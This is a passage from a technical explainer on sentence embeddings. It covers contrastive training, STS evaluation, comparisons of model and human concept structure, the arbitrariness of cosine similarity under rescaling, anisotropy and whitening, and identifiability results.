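| Candidate | Role | Cosine | exp(cosine/τ) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kid plays outside in the yard. | match | 0.6 | 403.4 | 72.7% |
| A dog is playing in the garden. | non-match | 0.5 | 148.4 | 26.8% |
| The bank raised its interest rates. | non-match | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.5% |

The loss is −ln 0.727 = 0.32. Its slope with respect to each cosine determines which way and how strongly training changes that cosine. For each non-match, the slope is the share divided by τ, which gives 2.7 for the dog sentence and 0.05 for the bank sentence. For the match, it is −(1 − 0.727)/0.1 = −2.7. Training therefore raises the cosine with the match, lowers the cosine with the dog sentence, and barely changes the cosine with the bank sentence, which is already far away. With τ = 1, the shares would be 40, 36 and 24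 percent, and the slope for the bank sentence would be two thirds of the slope for the dog sentence.

The dog sentence shares most of its words with the anchor, while the match shares almost none. Many steps like this one make the vectors less sensitive to wording and more sensitive to whatever the matched pairs have in common. The loss doesn't specify that common feature, which depends on how the training set pairs sentences. If it paired them by setting, the dog sentence could be the match, and the same loss would move the vectors for children in gardens and dogs in gardens closer together.

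### The table behind the loss

The contrastive loss has nearly the same target as word2vec. Suppose the non-matches are a random sample of all texts. The best possible guess then gives each candidate y a probability proportional to P(y | x)/P(y), which is how much more often y is the match for x than chance would make it. The loss has exp(cos/τ) in that place, so the ideal cosine satisfies

cos(x, y)/τ = PMI(x, y) + constant.

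*Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings* (Tehenan, 2025) builds a theory of sentence vectors on this relation. For example, suppose y makes up one in 10,000 texts overall but one in ten of the texts paired with x. The ratio of these frequencies is 1,000, and its natural log, the PMI, is 6.9. At τ = 0.1, the cosine of x and y should be 0.69 higher than the cosine of x and a text paired with x at the chance rate. As with word2vec, real vectors match these values only approximately.

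However, two sentences "co-occur" in this table when somebody puts them into a training set as a match. Factorising the word table recovers structure that was already in ordinary text, where people write words near each other for reasons that have nothing to do with embeddings. The sentence table also contains the decisions of whoever assembled the pairs.

### From Sentence-BERT to current encoders

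The original BERT takes two sentences as a single input to compare them, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs of the model. Reimers and Gurevych avoided this in 2019 with Sentence-BERT, which runs each sentence through the model once, pools the token vectors and compares the resulting sentence vectors by cosine similarity. They tuned it on sentence pairs that people had labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it.

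SimCSE (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) applied the contrastive loss in two versions. The supervised version matches a sentence with one that follows from it, and adds a contradicting sentence as an extra non-match. The unsupervised version needs no labels. It passes the same sentence through the model twice, randomly switching off some of the network's values each time, and treats the two slightly different vectors as the match.

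In 2025 and 2026, developers applied the same method to much larger models. *CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) uses encoders made from language models with billions of parameters, such as NV-Embed-v2, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, compared with 768 for the smaller SimCSE. Users can put an instruction before the text to specify the kind of similarity they want. Developers also train small encoders to imitate larger ones. One example is jina-embeddings-v5-text, a 2026 model that *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) cites. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) presents a single encoder for several media.

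### Testing cosines against people's ratings

Semantic textual similarity (STS) is the standard test of whether such cosines follow meaning. People rate pairs of sentences from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning), and researchers compare the ratings with the model's cosines. *ReverseEOL* lists the seven English datasets in common use: one for each year from 2012 to 2016, plus STS-B and SICK-R.

The score is Spearman's rank correlation, usually multiplied by 100. Suppose people rate four pairs 5, 4, 2 and 0, and the model's cosines for them are 0.95, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70. The model has swapped the two middle pairs, so their ranks are each off by one, and the score is

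1 − 6 × (0² + 1² + 1² + 0²) / [4 × (4² − 1)] = 0.8.

Only the order of the cosines matters, so a model can do well even if its vectors all point in a narrow range of directions (anisotropy) and every cosine is above 0.7.

The table gives averages over the seven datasets. Liu and colleagues list the scores for untuned BERT and unsupervised SimCSE. The GloVe score, for a plain average of fixed word vectors, comes from Reimers and Gurevych's 2019 paper, and the last row comes from the SimCSE paper.

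| Method | Tuning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, vector of the opening marker | none | 29.2 |
| BERT, mean pooling | none | 54.8 |
| GloVe, average of word vectors | none | 61.3 |
| SimCSE on BERT | same sentence twice | 76.3 |
| SimCSE on BERT | labelled pairs | 81.6 |

Averaging word vectors gives a score of about 60, higher than both versions of untuned BERT, although it ignores word order and context. A method can therefore reach about 60 using only which words the two sentences contain and which words are related. Only the part of a model's score above that level can be evidence that it represents what whole sentences share.

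In 2022 Muennighoff and colleagues combined STS with other tasks in the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes as the de facto standard leaderboard. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) lists 41 datasets of seven types in the second English version, including retrieval, classification and clustering. The overall score averages different metrics across all of them, so a model can rank high on MTEB without agreeing closely with people's ratings.

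The STS datasets within MTEB are more informative on this point, and current encoders score very high on some of them. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reports results for recent encoders on the original STS-B sentences and on a harder version. Seven of these encoders scored between 72.5 and 94.8 on the original. All seven did worse on the harder version, by 1 to 14 points, and the best fell from 94.8 to 83.6. We can't tell from the drop alone whether models have learned peculiarities of a test that has been public since 2017 or whether the harder sentences are harder for people too.

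A score near 95 is also suspicious because people don't agree with each other that well. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) had people do 16 of MTEB's tasks and gave 13 encoders the same items. On the STS tasks, the correlation between two annotators ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. Scored against the official ratings, people averaged 83.1 on the four English datasets, while the best encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, got 88.5. An encoder can beat a person here because the official rating of a pair is typically an average over several raters, and a model can predict that average more closely than any one rater does.

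The samples were small, with 30 to 50 pairs per dataset. For 40 pairs and a correlation of 0.83, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.91, so one English dataset couldn't establish a difference between people and the best model. In Arabic the gap was large and in the opposite direction, with the human annotator scoring 67.5 and the best encoder 40.9. An encoder that agrees with human judgement in English therefore may not do so in other languages.

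People disagree about how similar two sentences are partly because the question doesn't specify what to compare. Two sentences about girls playing tennis describe the same sport but may mention dresses of different colours. Zhang and colleagues use a dataset that rates each sentence pair twice, once under a condition that makes the sentences similar and once under one that makes them different. They used a corrected version because the original ratings had many errors. Without training for this task, the best of six encoders reached a rank correlation of only 38 (out of 100), and both SimCSE models stayed below 9. High STS scores thus show that an encoder matches people's overall impression of similarity, which blends many aspects.

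### How much of the agreement is built in

If an encoder is trained on paraphrases, its match with human judgements of paraphrases partly reproduces the training labels. Training can't directly supply the right cosine for sentences it didn't include, so success on those is a form of generalisation. It is a limited form when the new sentences resemble the training sentences, as with captions and news headlines, which are common in both training and test data.

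The unsupervised version of SimCSE had no similarity judgements to learn from, because it matched each sentence only with itself, but it still raised BERT's score from 54.8 to 76.3. The supervised version, which used labelled pairs, scored about five points higher. Most of the information must therefore have been in BERT before tuning, but the cosine similarity of its pooled vectors captured it poorly.

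Liu and colleagues avoid tuning altogether, and pooling as well. They represent a sentence by the texts that could follow it, on the idea that two sentences mean the same to a model if it would continue them in the same ways. For a sentence u and a continuation t of m tokens, they define

M(t | u) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p₁ to pₘ are the probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens of t. The distance between sentences u and v is the average of

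|log M(t | u) − log M(t | v)|

over continuations sampled from both. They draw 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each sentence.

Suppose a continuation has an average token probability of 0.20 after "A man sliced a plastic bottle with a sword" and 0.18 after "The man used a sword to slice a plastic bottle". It adds |ln 0.20 − ln 0.18| = 0.11 to the sum for that pair of sentences. If its average probability after "A dog is barking at a fly" is 0.05, it adds 1.39 to the sum for the first sentence and this one. The method is equivalent to comparing two rows of the table of logits that Golowich and colleagues studied, using a sample of the futures.

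Averaged over the seven STS datasets, this method scored 65.7 with the language model Falcon-7B. Cosines between Falcon's next-token predictions scored 22.4 when taken after the last token and 24.5 when averaged over the sentence. Scores mostly rose with the size of the model:

| Model | Score from continuations |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-2-XL | 56.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 65.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 65.3 |
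| LLaMA-33B | 66.6 |

None of these models was tuned on sentence similarity, though Liu and colleagues chose the distance formula and the number of continuations using a validation set with human ratings. Some agreement with human judgement therefore comes from next-token prediction alone. But averaged GloVe vectors score 61.3, which is higher than both GPT-2 models and within about five points of the rest. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models capture which sentences are related than that they represent whole sentences in some richer way.

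Continuations can also express one-way relations, which a cosine can't because it is the same in both directions. For example, "A corgi is running" implies "A dog is running", but not the reverse. Liu and colleagues predict the direction of such an inference by checking which sentence's likely continuations come closer to containing the other's. This method was right for 58 to 66 percent of sentence pairs and 63 to 68 percent of word pairs from WordNet, where random guessing would be right for 50 percent.

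### Directions for what sentences share

An STS score measures how well sentence vectors reflect overall similarity, but not which properties they encode. Tehenan looks for these properties by collecting sentences that share a feature, such as having a dog as their subject, scaling their vectors to length 1, and averaging them. The direction of the average represents the feature. Assuming the vectors scatter evenly around one central direction, this is the maximum-likelihood estimate of that direction.

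The mean of a set is always central, so its closeness to the members proves little. If the members of a large set have pairwise cosines of 0.5, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the mean, whatever the set contains. A better test is whether the sentence with the general word is central. Tehenan filled sentence frames with words from WordNet and checked in four encoders whether "There is a corgi" was closer to "There is a dog" than to sentences about other breeds.

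| Category | Specific sentence is closest to a more general one | General sentence is closest to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| mammal | 67–81% | 63–75% |
| food | 68–73% | 88–100% |
| plant | 60–74% | 63–88% |
| cognition | 44–73% | 25–38% |

The method works for concrete things but does poorly on cognition. The figures behind the last column are all multiples of 12.5 percent, which suggests that each category had about eight general sentences, so the differences in that column could be due to chance. Similarity should fall from *dog* to *mammal* to *animal*, but this order held in only 54 to 74 percent of cases. Tehenan found that *animal* was often closer than *mammal* and suspects that word frequency is the cause.

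He also used real questions from the TREC collection, which each have a coarse label (such as "human" or "location") and a finer one. In 61 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the encoder and the class, a question was more similar to the average of its fine class than to that of its coarse class. Nested categories would produce this result, but small groups also produce it, because each question makes up a larger share of a small group's average unless the average excludes that question.

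The strongest result comes from comparing class averages with a linear probe. Tehenan computed three averages per class and gave each question the label of the nearest one. This method assigned the correct coarse label to 79.2 percent of questions and the correct fine label to 71.4 percent. A probe trained on 80 percent of the questions and tested on the rest scored 88.5 and 71.2 percent. The probe's success on new questions shows that the encoders represent question type in a way that generalises. For the fine classes, plain averages capture question type about as well as the trained probe. No experiment changed a vector along one of these directions to test the effect.

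Sentence vectors inherit other properties from their tokens. Tehenan and colleagues trained probes on the token vectors of three encoders, using 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus. For one encoder, a linear probe identified parts of speech with an accuracy of up to 0.89, against 0.94 for a nonlinear probe, so most of this grammatical information can be decoded linearly. They then expressed each token vector as a sparse sum of learned features. Of the tokens where one feature was strong, 92 percent were adjectives modifying a noun (*technical*, *major*, *cool*). The features match grammar partly because the training objective rewarded them for predicting grammatical labels. Mean pooling averages the token vectors, so the sentence vector is a sum of the same features, each weighted by its average strength across the tokens.

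### Odd one out

Sentence ratings depend on what raters take "similar" to mean. Psychologists often ask a simpler question: which of three items is the odd one out? The third item gives the context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), *tomato* and *milk* go together as food if the third item is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

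In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision this question about 1,854 everyday objects. ChatGPT-3.5 got descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision got pictures. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets, 0.44 percent of all possible ones, and Du and colleagues compared the results with 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people.

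To summarise the choices, they gave each object a vector with no negative entries and mostly zeros, and fitted the vectors so that the probability of k being the odd one out among i, j and k is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

If the dot products are 2 for *cat* and *dog*, 1 for *cat* and *car*, and 0 for *dog* and *car*, then *car* is the odd one out with probability 7.4/11.1 = 67 percent. The formula has the same form as the contrastive loss, with choices in place of matched pairs. Fitting it in effect factorises a table of 1.7 million pairwise similarities into 66 numbers per object. The study kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier work had found 66 for people.

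| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly (chance 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories (chance 10%) | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

Each column compares a set of vectors with choices from the same source, so the first row measures how well 66 numbers summarise those choices and doesn't measure agreement with people. It does show that the vectors generalise to new triplets, though they had already been fitted to other triplets containing the same objects. The last row shows that categories emerge from the choices even though nobody used them to fit the vectors. The classifier had to categorise objects whose labels it hadn't seen.

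To measure agreement with people, Du and colleagues correlated the models' dimensions with human ones. Of the 66 dimensions for ChatGPT-3.5, 31 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 for Gemini. The matches included animals, food, vehicles and electronics. People also had dimensions for *red*, *white*, *black* and *tubular* that the language model lacked, while the models divided food more finely, into vegetables, fruit and frozen treats. The correlations don't depend on the researchers' names for the dimensions.

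Two other studies also found that language models match people less well on sensory features. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested the internal vectors of LLaMA3-70B on the same kind of human choices. The predictions fell short of 67.7 percent, the maximum accuracy that agreement among people would allow, and diverged from people on visual dimensions. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared about 4,442 words and reached the conclusion in their title, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Text evidently contains less information about how things look and feel than about what kind of things they are.

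Du and colleagues fitted their vectors to the models' answers, so the 66 dimensions need not exist inside the model. They checked this with open models, where they could also compute the cosine between two objects' internal vectors. For Llama 3.1, the similarities from choices and from cosines had a correlation of 0.55 and matched human judgements about equally well (0.51 and 0.49). For Qwen2-VL, a model that also takes images, the correlation was only 0.38, and the similarities from choices matched human judgements much better than those from cosines (0.70 against 0.42). The Qwen2-VL cosines came only from the part of the model that processes images, which may explain some of the difference.

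*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated the similarity of 30 items using different tasks, including listing their features and judging triplets. People's answers gave much the same structure in every task, but the models' answers gave structures that varied with the task. If that is right, no single result, whether from choices or from cosines, can represent "the model's concepts". The models tested are now old, and Du and colleagues' are not much newer. Later results will also be harder to interpret, because *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the 66 human dimensions to align models with people, and a model's agreement with people on this test is weaker evidence if its training included the answers.

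### Broad categories and finer distinctions

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The studies covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers took the internal vectors for these words directly from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

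To test whether the vectors reflected the human categories, the researchers sorted them automatically into as many clusters as there were categories and measured the overlap on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models' fixed input vectors averaged about 0.45, and the best layer of each model averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. These scores are clear evidence of grouping, since psychologists had fixed the categories decades earlier. Word2vec and GloVe also came close to the large models, which indicates that word co-occurrence is enough to produce most of the grouping.

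The models matched human judgements of typicality less well. Shani and colleagues ranked the items in a category by the cosine between the item and the category's name, such as *robin* and *bird*, and correlated this ranking with people's typicality rankings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT's input vectors and below 0.15 for most GPT-type models. In the layers where the clusters matched human categories best, the correlation with typicality was even weaker.

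The loss of detail resembles what happens when factorisation keeps too few dimensions and gives *cat* and *dog* the same vector. But models with thousands of dimensions can represent the difference, so truncation can't be the whole explanation. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, because the test measures typicality only by the cosine between two words. Du and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL show that a model's answers can match human judgements much better than its cosines do. A probe trained on typicality ratings for some categories and tested on others would be a fairer test of whether the model encodes the distinction.

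Shani and colleagues conclude more broadly that models favour compression where people keep rich detail. They score a set of clusters by adding two quantities. The first is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. Identifying one of eight items takes three bits. Knowing its cluster provides one of those bits if there are two clusters of four, and two if there are four clusters of two. The second quantity is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their cluster. A low total means efficient compression, and the models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

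This comparison favours the models. Human categories have no coordinates of their own, so their spread has to be measured in a vector space, and the clustering algorithm chooses its clusters to keep their spread in such a space small. Any grouping made on other grounds, even a sensible one, will tend to look less compact. The typicality results don't rely on this comparison, so they are better evidence that the vectors miss something people know about categories.

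## When one model allows many different similarities

Training adjusts a model's vectors to improve its predictions. The cosines between those vectors are a by-product, and many different sets of cosines are compatible with exactly the same predictions.

### Rescaling without changing a prediction

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for matrix factorisation. They studied recommender systems, which factorise a table of which users chose which items, but the argument works equally well for words and contexts. Let the rows of A be the word vectors and the rows of B the context vectors, and suppose that ABᵀ fits the data. Let D be a diagonal matrix with positive entries d₁, d₂, …, so that multiplying by D stretches or shrinks each coordinate by its own factor. Then

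(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ.

If we multiply each coordinate i of the word vectors by a nonzero number dᵢ and divide the same coordinate of the context vectors by dᵢ, the dot products between word and context vectors stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the dot product of two word vectors w and v changes from w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … to d₁²w₁v₁ + d₂²w₂v₂ + …, and their cosine similarity can change too.

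The two-dimensional vectors for *cat* and *car*, taken from the leading eigenvectors of a four-word table, show how large the effect can be. We can treat words and contexts as separate factors that start out equal.

| | *cat* (word) | *car* (word) | *car* (context) | *cat* (word) · *car* (context) | Cosine of the two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | (0.671, 0.592) | (0.671, −0.592) | (0.671, −0.592) | 0.1 | 0.125 |
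| Second coordinate doubled | (0.671, 1.183) | (0.671, −1.183) | (0.671, −0.296) | 0.1 | −0.51 |
| First coordinate doubled | (1.342, 0.592) | (1.342, −0.592) | (0.335, −0.592) | 0.1 | 0.67 |

All three versions fit the table equally well, but their cosines make *cat* and *car* nearly unrelated in one, opposed in another and similar in the third. A word's nearest neighbour can also change. With all four dimensions, the cosine is 0.6 for *cat* and *dog* and 0.1 for *cat* and *car*. Doubling the third coordinate, which separates *cat* from *dog*, lowers the first cosine to 0 but the second only to 0.08, so *car* is now closer to *cat* than *dog* is.

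### What sets the scale

Whether D can be chosen freely depends on the regularisation, a penalty that training adds to discourage large numbers. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties, λ‖ABᵀ‖² and λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²). Here X is the table of users and items, XA holds the user vectors, B holds the item vectors, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The penalty on the product leaves D free because rescaling doesn't change the product, but the penalty on the separate factors fixes D. Suppose each factor is a single number and their product has to be 4. The squares of 1 and 4 add up to 17, while those of 2 and 2 add up to 8, so the penalty on the separate factors is smaller for 2 and 2. The square of the product is 16 either way. The penalty on the product therefore doesn't give unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which it gave better predictions on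 unseen data.

Their extreme case uses that penalty and as many dimensions as items. If the singular value decomposition of X is UΣVᵀ, the best product is ABᵀ = VSVᵀ, where S is diagonal with entries 1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²) and σᵢ is the i-th singular value. We can split this product in different ways without changing the predicted score for any user and item. If we choose A = VS and B = V, the rows of B are orthogonal unit vectors, so the cosine between any two different items is 0. If we instead choose A = V and B = VS, the cosines between users are the same as in the raw table.

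Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five clusters, and learned 50-dimensional vectors. The patterns of cosine similarities between items differed greatly across three moderate rescalings, and differed again under the penalty on separate factors. Steck and colleagues compared these patterns by eye and did not score how well each one recovered the clusters.

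The word2vec objective, as derived earlier, has no penalty and depends only on dot products between words and contexts, so it leaves D free as well. Gradual training still settles on one scaling. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the table ABᵀ. With infinitely small steps, A changes at the rate −GB and B at the rate −GᵀA. It follows that AᵀA and BᵀB both change at the rate

−(AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA),

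so the difference between them never changes. If all the vectors start out tiny, this difference stays close to zero, which forces words and contexts to share the scale equally. For *cat* and *car*, equal sharing gives the cosine of 0.125. The cosines of such a model are therefore less accidental than the algebra suggests, but they depend on the training method as well as the data. Starting from large, unequal vectors could give the same fit with different cosines.

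### Beyond stretching

Any invertible matrix can replace D, as long as the change to the other factor cancels it out. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this freedom in a language model's output layer, where multiplying the token vectors by an invertible matrix and the context vectors by its inverse transpose leaves every probability unchanged.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, transformed the vectors in one layer of small image networks and undid the change in the next layer's weights. When the transformation stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, about 37 percent of the images got a new nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, but every predicted label stayed the same. Cain cautions that larger transformers have other components, such as normalisation layers, which may restrict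 which transformations leave the output unchanged.

In a transformer, the freedom also depends on which vectors are compared. An attention head decides how much weight to give a token from the dot product of two vectors, a "query" and a "key". Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that changes to the queries can cancel changes to the keys, so the dot products stay the same even when the cosines between keys change. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to those cosines, can therefore discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. This particular change doesn't affect the vectors that pass from layer to layer, so it gives no reason to doubt their cosines.

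### Training on vectors of length one

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from applying cosine to vectors trained for dot products. Contrastive training usually scales every vector to length 1 before computing the loss. Rescaling the coordinates by D would generally change these lengths, so on this account D can no longer be chosen freely.

The proof has a gap. If an item vector b has length 1 both before and after division by D, then

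(d₁⁻² − 1)b₁² + (d₂⁻² − 1)b₂² + … = 0.

Bouhsine infers that b must be zero in every coordinate where d differs from 1, but positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, if D has d₁⁻² = 1.5 and d₂⁻² = 0.5, the items (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) both keep length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5.

The conclusion still holds if there are enough varied items, because each one adds an equation that the same D has to satisfy. In k dimensions, k independent equations rule out every D except the one that changes nothing. If any invertible map is allowed, it takes k(k + 1)/2 independent equations, or about 295,000 for 768 dimensions, to rule out everything except rotations and reflections, which don't affect cosines. A large collection of texts can supply that many equations if its vectors vary enough.

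An encoder such as SimCSE also computes its loss from the same kind of cosines that people later use, so changing the cosines generally changes the loss. Bouhsine lists sentence-transformers and CLIP (which matches images with captions) among the models the reply covers. It doesn't cover word2vec, recommender systems trained on dot products, or the internal vectors of an untuned language model. Bouhsine concedes that scaling vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because by then the stretching has already changed their directions. Shani and colleagues compared typicality ratings with cosines between vectors that the reply doesn't cover, so the low correlations they found may partly reflect the stretching.

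A unique similarity can still be wrong. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, distinguish two properties that people often treat as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run gives the same result, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it matches the unobserved factors that produced the data. For contrastive training, they cite a proof that the vectors are fixed up to rotations, reflections and shifts, but the proof assumes a condition on how matched examples vary, and nobody can check that condition without already knowing the true factors. Steck and colleagues also leave open whether the unique cosines from their penalty on separate factors are the best ones.

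The contrastive loss also leaves the values of the cosines largely arbitrary. The ideal cosine is τ times the PMI of the two texts, plus a constant. Halving the temperature τ halves the ideal gaps between cosines, and adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the loss unchanged. A cosine of 0.7 can therefore indicate closely related texts in one encoder but be typical of random pairs in another.

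### Crowded vectors

Some models give almost every pair of texts a high cosine. In *Correlation Is Not Enough*, Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026) compared "cortisol" with "stock market" in three biomedical encoders and got cosines of 0.77, 0.85 and 0.93, an average of 0.85. The average for "cortisol" and "stress hormone" was only slightly higher, at 0.88.

This crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions is called anisotropy. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured it in 19 encoders. The simplest measure is the average cosine between random pairs of vectors. Another is the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate. If 768 coordinates varied equally, that share would be 0.13 percent.

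| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| BERT | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.445 | 0.5% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |

A third measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many dimensions the vectors really use. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, it equals

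(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This is 768 if all 768 variances are equal and 1 if only one of them isn't zero. For GPT-2 it is about 2.

The measures disagree about E5-large because vectors can be crowded together for different reasons. One possible reason is that they all share a large offset. For example, (10, 1, 1) and (10, −1, −1) have a cosine of 0.96, although their last two coordinates have opposite signs. If every vector in the collection has this 10, centring (subtracting the average vector) removes it, and the cosine becomes −1.

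Centring doesn't help if the large coordinate varies. Suppose it is 10 for half the texts and −10 for the other half. Then (10, 1, 1) has a cosine of 0.96 with (10, −1, −1) but −0.96 with (−10, 1, 1), which matches it in both other coordinates. The large coordinate contributes 100 or −100 to the dot product, while the others contribute 1 or −1 each. Dividing each coordinate by its typical size turns the three vectors into (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1), and the cosines become −0.33 and 0.33. The nearest neighbour has changed, which is an improvement only if the large coordinate carries little information about meaning.

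Whitening does this for all directions at once, including those that don't line up with a coordinate. It centres the vectors and multiplies them by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. If someone has transformed the vectors by an invertible matrix, whitening undoes everything except a rotation or reflection, as *Heterogeneous Sheaf Neural Networks* (2024) proves for vectors that span the whole space. Rotations and reflections don't change dot products, as *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) explains, so whitened cosines are the same for every transformed version of a model.

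This makes them unique, but again not necessarily right. Whitening the four-dimensional vectors for *cat*, *dog*, *car* and *bus* without centring them gives every pair a cosine of 0, as in the extreme case of Steck and colleagues, because whitening removes the eigenvalues. The result is less drastic with many more words than dimensions, but weak patterns still get the same weight as strong ones. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) notes that whitening can greatly amplify noise in directions with almost no variance, and proposes a softer version that limits this.

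The choice of geometry also affects the right angles in Kiho Park and colleagues' account of hierarchy. They measure angles with a "causal inner product", chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes this inner product as whitening based on the covariance of the token vectors. Yao and colleagues cite the criticism that vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly at right angles anyway, and that whitening can produce such angles by itself.

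### When another measure beats cosine

Parupudi tested cosine against 18 other similarity measures on seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. An encoder counted as crowded if its largest coordinate had more than 1 percent of the variance. The table gives average rank correlations with the labels.

| | Nine crowded encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
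| Gain from a rank-based measure | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Gain from summed absolute differences | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Cosine after removing the ten leading directions | 0.417 | 0.588 |

The rank-based measure replaces each entry of a vector with its rank within that vector, then correlates the ranks of two vectors. The largest entry therefore counts only as the top rank, however large it is. Across the 19 encoders, the best alternative to cosine tended to improve on it more when the largest coordinate held a greater share of the variance (rank correlation 0.86).

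Removing the ten leading principal directions from the crowded encoders cut the best alternative's advantage over cosine by 87 percent, while removing ten random directions cut it by only 10 percent. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem, though removing them also removes any information they carry. That information was evidently useful in the well-spread encoders, where cosine did slightly worse without it. Even with the leading directions removed, the crowded encoders scored far below the well-spread ones, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

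Training a model with cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that its embeddings will be well spread out. E5-Mistral was trained this way, but its embeddings are crowded together and other measures beat cosine on it. Multilingual BERT's embeddings are well spread out without such training. A high average cosine can also be harmless. In E5-large, random pairs have an average cosine of 0.70, yet no alternative beats cosine by a useful margin. This would make sense if the excess is mostly a shared offset that raises all cosines together.

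The study has one author, and its texts are short and mostly English. Its results help in choosing a measure, but they don't show that ranks better reflect what a model represents. Rotating all the vectors leaves every cosine unchanged but can change the rank order of each vector's entries, so rank-based similarity depends even more on the choice of coordinates than cosine does.

### Structure that every equivalent model shares

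Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a limit on this freedom. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, state it for a family that includes language models. If two models with the same number of dimensions give identical probabilities for every text, and at least one of them uses all its dimensions, then their final-layer vectors differ only by an invertible linear map. Adding the same vector to every token vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The predictions therefore determine the features of the geometry that every invertible linear map preserves.

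Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the transformations they survive. Applied to the structures in the earlier sections, their analysis gives this:

| Structure | After an arbitrary invertible linear map |
|---|---|
| Predictions, with the other factor adjusted | the same |
| Rank, and which vectors lie in a common plane | the same |
| Parallelogram with exactly equal offsets | still a parallelogram |
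| Property that a linear probe can read | still readable, with new probe weights |
| Circle of months | an ellipse, with the months in the same order |
| Cosines, right angles, nearest neighbours | can change |
| Order of the principal components | can change |

The abstraction score α of Yang and colleagues is the cosine between two directions for the same property. If α is 1, the directions are parallel and stay parallel under any such map, but a score of 0.5 can become almost any value between −1 and 1.

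In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. One such property is that the offset from *easy* to *easiest* is parallel to the offset from *lucky* to *luckiest*. The conditions matter because a model may have dimensions that don't affect its predictions. The vectors can differ freely in those dimensions, so offsets that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in another that makes the same predictions.

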